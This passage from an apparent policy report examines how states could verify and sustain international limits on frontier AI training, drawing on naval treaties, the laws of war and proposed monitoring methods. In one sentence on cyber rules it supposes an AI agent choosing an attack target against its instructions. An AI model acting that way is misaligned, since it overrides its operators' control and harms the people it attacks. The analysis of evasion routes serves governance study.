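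Power meters are more useful for checking a data centre's accounts. The owner declares all the work its chips have done, and monitors compare the total with the electricity used. The 10,000 chips in the earlier worked example can perform about 10^25 calculations in 30 days, about ten times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 for a training run. A forbidden run could therefore go undetected if the comparison is off by 10 percent. If ten such sites shared the run, an error of 1 percent at each would be enough to hide it.

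Baker, Kulp and colleagues make this problem easier in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by looking only for much larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips as fast as those in the example would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 calculations in three months, roughly fifteen times the draft treaty's ceiling. Methods that work at that scale might not be accurate enough for the stricter treaty.

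Monitors also have to check that the declared work is genuine. The developer can save snapshots of a model during training, and monitors can then repeat the calculations for randomly chosen intervals between snapshots to see whether they arrive at the next one. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, 50 random checks have about a 92 percent chance of exposing at least one. But monitors need the developer's code and data to repeat the calculations, so they would have to work in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

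Chips could instead keep signed records of what they run. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give monitors the clearest view, but it requires trust in whoever designed and made the chips. A Chinese official would have to believe that an American chip had no hidden flaw that American intelligence could exploit. Owners might also have to replace older chips that lack the right security features.

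Devices attached to existing chips avoid some of this. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. Another device is a separate processor placed beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test such a device in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use.

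Slowing the connections between groups of chips is a cruder method, but it needs no access to anyone's code. Suppose each group has 128 chips. Groups training a model with 100 billion parameters together have to share an adjustment for every parameter at each step, or about 200 gigabytes. A group that only answers users' questions sends out text, which is roughly 0.4 megabytes a second even at 100,000 tokens a second. If connections were limited to that speed, sharing the adjustments for a single step would take almost six days, and training takes thousands of steps.

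Slow connections would not stop a group of chips from training alone, though. A group of 128 chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about seven and a half months. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication. The method is therefore better at preventing a sudden, very large training run than at enforcing a low limit.

### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff as separate ways to detect a violation, alongside chip records, network taps and sensors such as power meters. The first three depend on people and need little new technology, and governments have used all of them before.

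If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. With only 20 people, it falls to 18 percent. Large training projects need many engineers, which seems to favour monitors, but the calculation assumes that people decide independently. A government can make all of them less likely to report by threatening their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its scale secret for years despite its huge staff. AI might also reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

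### What is ready

| Method | When governments could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Now | Misses undeclared chips and requires access |
| Satellite images and power records | Now | Show a site's size better than its use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Now, with little preparation | Nobody knows how well they would work |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing technology | Lets each group train alone |
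| Tamper-proof devices on existing chips | After up to two years of work for one design | Both sides have to trust the device |
| Re-running samples of training | After more research | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure records made by the chips | After more research, probably years | Both sides have to trust the chipmaker |

Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research. Baker and colleagues warn that until there is substantial progress, governments will probably be able to get around the technical methods. Both groups still think verification is feasible. Scher and Thiergart argue that countries in a hurry can often make up for missing technology by granting inspectors more access. That is technically true, but it means a treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely on the methods that reveal the most secrets, and Coe and Vaynman expect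 rivals to refuse the extra access.

Checks also have to happen soon enough. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model gives monitors information but no warning. The 10,000 chips in the example would pass the draft treaty's ceiling in three days, so monthly visits would be far too infrequent. Continuous monitoring could be fast enough, but it would also collect much more information. Daley also notes that models that reason at length before answering can gain new abilities without a new training run, so even perfect monitoring of training would miss some progress.

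### Better monitoring, better spying

Better technology can make it harder to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Suppose a laboratory sends a rival government only a weekly statement that its chips stayed within the limit. Daley argues that even these statements, collected for years and combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, may reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. AI makes these inferences easier, so a government deciding what data to share has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from it.

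A cautious government will respond by providing less data. Its rival will then be less certain of compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the rival's country will demand closer monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis restores some certainty, but it also increases what a spy could learn. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can leave fewer agreements that both governments would accept.

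Daley mainly proposes designing monitoring to separate proof of compliance from all other information, and letting the inspected country audit what the monitors collected and kept. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this approach would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. No treaty could stop intelligence agencies from combining the official data with what they learn by other means.

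Engineers also can't decide alone how much certainty is enough. They can estimate the chance of catching an undeclared run of a given size within a week, but whether 60 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm a government expects from the runs it would miss. The 1963 dispute over how many inspections to allow was really about the same kind of judgment. The evidence politicians ask for isn't always the evidence experts need. According to the chief American negotiator of New START, whom Baker cites, the treaty's verification no longer depended on exchanging data from missile test flights. The treaty included the exchange anyway, because some senators thought it had been central to the success of START I.

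The same verification measures can therefore satisfy one government and alarm another. In the model at the start of this section, the required chance of detection rose from 43 to 77 percent when the gain from cheating grew by half. A senator who regards frontier AI as an ordinary commercial technology might accept chip counts and a few inspectors. A senator who thinks it could disarm the United States would want near certainty, and would have to let Chinese inspectors see almost as much in return.

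## Whether an agreement would last

A government that can verify an agreement today may still want to leave it in three years, when models are better and more countries can build them. Past treaties give some idea of how often this happens, although a count of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted them by how compliance is checked: an independent body inspects, states report on themselves, states can only raise concerns with one another, or nobody checks. The last group is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and, by this count, none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need trust between states that are highly vulnerable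 to one another.

The counts can't establish whether an agreement would last, because they record when governments signed agreements, not how long the agreements lasted or whether anyone cheated. The end of the Cold War could also explain the 1990s peak in several ways. The counts don't show that oversight makes agreements last either, because governments tend to demand inspectors where they expect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention never had inspectors and is still in force, while the INF Treaty and New START had them and have ended, but this doesn't mean that inspections caused those treaties to end.

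The classification, which came out of a two-day research event, is also rough. Wan and colleagues list SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, although it relied on each side's own satellites. Five Central Asian countries signed a treaty in 2006 that requires international nuclear inspections, so the count for the 2000s could reasonably be one instead of zero.

### When states answer violations in kind

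Wars provide better evidence on why states keep agreements, because no court can stop a violation during the fighting. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) judged how well each side in each pair of enemies in the 48 wars mentioned earlier followed the rules on subjects such as chemical weapons, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. States complied fully in 41 percent of the 947 cases with usable evidence and committed frequent major violations in 6 percent.

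Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. Morrow rated compliance on four levels, and the two sides were at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases and no more than one level apart in all but 76. This supports the claim that states usually answer violations in kind, but the match is loose, and Morrow denies that it is "a tit-for-tat process". His data describe whole wars, so they can't show how quickly one side responded to the other. An especially deadly war could make both armies behave worse without either copying the other, though the pattern remains when Morrow accounts for how deadly each war was.

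States at war rarely showed restraint while the other side committed frequent major violations. Those that did often could not retaliate, as when the United States and its allies bombed North Korean cities. Reciprocity therefore protects a country only while it can retaliate, and a country that fell far behind in AI would lose this protection under an AI agreement.

Each side also has to know what the other has done. Morrow calls doubt about this "noise". States complied best with limits on chemical weapons, which soldiers can use only if commanders supply them, and worst with protections for civilians, whom any armed soldier can harm. When a soldier kills a prisoner, the enemy can't easily tell whether it was one soldier's crime or his government's policy. If the enemy retaliates too hard, it may start a spiral of retaliation that neither government wants. If it does nothing, the other government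 has less reason to discipline its troops.

A limit on very large training runs resembles the ban on chemical weapons in that few organizations could break it and a violation would usually involve a decision by senior people. A rule on autonomous drones is more like the rules on treatment of prisoners. A sergeant under fire could switch off the requirement for human approval, and the enemy would see only the attack. A rule on cyber operations would be harder still to maintain, because the victim may not know which country attacked, or whether an AI agent chose the target against its instructions.

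Noise also produces false alarms. If monitors wrongly report a violation in 2 percent of months, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 70 percent, so a government that withdrew at the first alarm would probably leave the agreement within that time.

Formal treaties may make reciprocity work better. Lamberth and Scharre think an agreement's legal status matters little, but Morrow found that enemies responded 28 to 162 percent more strongly to each other's violations when both had ratified the relevant treaty. He thinks ratification helps because it settles what each side expects of the other. The evidence is less encouraging for a treaty with China, because Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies were more likely to comply after their own ratification, but that ratifying made no difference to how other governments behaved.

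Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, reports that violations occur early in a war. A state that gains by breaking a rule has little reason to wait. Years of peacetime compliance with a rule on autonomous weapons would therefore be little evidence that states would follow it when a war began. Retaliation would also be slower under limits on developing AI than under the laws of war. An army can retaliate within days, while a government that answered a forbidden training run with its own might need months.

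### What navies built instead of battleships

Even when states comply with an agreement, they can compete in whatever it leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the classic case. According to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), its five signatories wanted above all to avoid a costly arms race. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships and other large warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, UK Treaty Series, 1924). It also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but a navy could have as many of them as it could afford.

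All five navies then treated the 10,000-ton limit as a target and built cruisers close to it. After a conference in 1927 failed to settle the matter, the three largest navies agreed in London in 1930 to cap their cruisers, with separate totals for those with heavy and light guns. Japan responded with the Mogami class, large ships with fifteen light guns each. Once the limits had expired, its navy replaced their turrets with ones that carried 8-inch guns. A country could similarly build drones that comply with an AI agreement and later make them autonomous by changing only their software.

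The limit on battleships also pushed resources into a newer weapon. The treaty allowed each country to convert two large ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons instead of scrapping them. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

A different problem was that any member could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though it would run until at least 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end it on that date. Japan wanted the right to a navy as large as the others'. The United States replied, in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security rather than equal armaments.

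The two years' notice gave governments time to negotiate, and in 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a successor without Japan (NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). But every navy also knew from the end date when it could start building. The London agreement had extended a pause in battleship construction through 1936 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), and Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937. Japanese designers had been working since 1934 on the Yamato, which was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The design work broke no rule, and a shipyard began building the ship in November 1937.

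A known end date also makes cheating more attractive. In the repeated game from earlier, restraint is worth 3 per period, racing 1 and undetected cheating 5, and each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose the other side catches a cheat after two periods. If the agreement continues indefinitely, keeping it is the better choice. If both sides know when it will end for good, cheating becomes the better choice once four or fewer periods remain. With four left, cheating is worth about 11.0 and restraint 10.3, while with five left, cheating is worth 11.7 and restraint 12.3. Each side can foresee this and may cheat earlier to avoid being second, so the agreement could collapse long before its last day. A good chance of renewal reduces the danger.

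### How technical progress erodes a compute limit

AI developers under a ceiling on training compute would have the same incentive as the naval designers to improve whatever the ceiling didn't limit, most obviously their algorithms. From 2012 to 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months, according to Lamberth and Scharre. If the computation needed to train general-purpose models fell at that rate, it would drop about a hundredfold in five years. A training run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model that had once required 10^26 FLOP.

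To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the ceiling to 10^22 FLOP over those five years. The 16 chips in the earlier example could do that many calculations in 18 days, and the draft treaty would let anyone own 16 chips without monitoring. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years. That interval suited battleships, but at the image-recognition rate, efficiency would increase about 1,600-fold in eight years. General-purpose models may not improve at that rate. The draft treaty's restrictions on research could slow progress, though AI systems that do research could speed it up.

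Developers could also use more computation when they run a model. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it produces. Producing ten million tokens of reasoning about one problem instead of a thousand takes ten thousand times as much computation, but that is only two millionths of the training ceiling.

Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model finds a working way into a network in 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 99.4 percent. An agreement that limited only training would not restrict the number of attempts.

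A third way around the ceiling is to train small models on a large model's answers. A developer could run the largest permitted model for months, keep its best answers and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model might do only a few tasks well, but that may be enough for an army. Governments could extend the limits to cover how developers run models and what they do with the results, though monitors would then have to examine far more ordinary work.

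### Who would have to take part

Governments would sign an AI agreement, but private companies would have to carry out much of it. The negotiators of the 1922 naval treaty faced a smaller version of this problem, because private shipyards sold warships to foreign navies. The treaty therefore barred members from letting their shipyards build vessels above its limits for anyone else. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for companies that train models in foreign data centres or rent computing power to foreign customers.

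If a company secretly exceeded the ceiling, the rival government would have to decide whether the violation was a crime or a policy, as it would with Morrow's soldiers. The company's own government could show that it was a crime by closing the project and letting inspectors see the evidence. If it protected the company instead, the rival would have good reason to treat the violation as official policy.

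Companies would also try to influence when the limits ended. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects those with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose, and to lobby governments as an expiry date approached. But not all companies would oppose a limit. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer slower development, although they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company may accept a limit more readily if the limit also binds its competitors.

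Other countries could undermine an agreement in two ways. They could train their own models, which would become cheaper as algorithms improved. If algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, the computing cost of a $100 million training run would fall to $1 million, which many more governments and companies could afford. They could also obtain a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

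In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, although Meta had tried to restrict access. Lamberth and Scharre also note that developers released open equivalents of two then-leading OpenAI models within 14 and 15 months. Suppose each organization that holds a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance per year of leaking or publishing it, after which no government could recall the copies. The chance of at least one release in five years is then 40 percent with two such organizations and 92 percent with ten.

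The number of countries an agreement needs therefore depends on what it covers.

| Agreement | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| **Hotline or incident channel** | The two countries that use it |
| **Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft** | Two navies at first, then others that operate in the same waters |
| **Human control of nuclear launches** | Useful between two countries, but complete only with all nuclear powers |
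| **Ceiling on the largest training runs** | The United States and China at first, with help from countries that make chips, then more countries as training gets cheaper |
| **Ban on autonomous weapons** | Most countries that make or use armed drones |
| **Keeping dangerous model weights secret** | Everyone who holds a copy |

Two countries can negotiate faster than a hundred, and each can more easily tell who has broken the agreement. A limit on AI training could start with just the United States and China, but they would have to bring in other countries before training became cheap enough for those outside the agreement to exceed the limit.

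### Loosening the limits or leaving

Governments that limit AI will also want to know when they can have its benefits. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed defines what success would allow it to end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. Finke therefore looks for conditions under which the parties could raise a limit on training compute in steps. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, some weaker developers remain outside the agreement, and no country can switch off another's chips.

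If an agreement sets conditions for lifting its limits, the ones that are easiest to verify tend to be the poorest measures of danger. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but that does not make AI safer. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might reject its conclusions. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

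Finke proposes setting the limits now and deciding later how to relax them. Governments took a similar approach to the ozone layer, signing a convention in 1985 that committed them mainly to research and then agreeing on binding restrictions in 1987. Under Finke's plan, the ceiling on AI would apply from the start, and a new organization would have five years to propose conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country that wanted the limits to end could simply reject both the conditions and an extension. Meanwhile, its companies could prepare for a large training run, as Japan's designers prepared the Yamato.

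A country could also leave early by giving four months' notice and citing extraordinary events. Finke based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre. Developers have built a leading data centre in as little as four months. If members had to wait longer than that before exceeding the ceiling, the outsider might catch up with them. Four months is fairly short by past standards, since 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites required at least that much notice.

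But the notice period also has to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. Suppose a country that gives notice is already running permitted models on 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples. After the four months, it could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's ceiling, in 29 days. A rival without spare chips might need a year to build a comparable data centre, the fastest schedule Finke cites for a planned one-gigawatt site. The rival would still have eight months of building left when the other country started training. A year's notice would protect the rival but leave both countries exposed to an outsider that could build in four months.

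The 1936 naval treaty allowed members to exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did so. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France used this provision to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building. An AI agreement could likewise raise its ceiling for all members at once when an outsider approached it, and require a year's notice from a member that wanted to leave for any other reason. Members could then respond to an outsider without giving up their inspections or letting one member get a head start. They would still have to agree on evidence that the outsider was approaching the ceiling, and a member that disliked the ceiling might secretly help an outsider to reach it.

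A longer notice period works only if the departing country observes it. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it argued that it therefore needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Limits on how much unused computing power each country may keep would reduce the danger from a sudden departure, but they would make it harder to respond to a country outside the agreement.

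Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI. Omitting it would make it harder for a member to leave over a minor grievance, but a great power that believed the agreement endangered it would probably leave anyway. Without the clause, the agreement would set no notice period, and the other members might learn of that country's decision only after it had started training.
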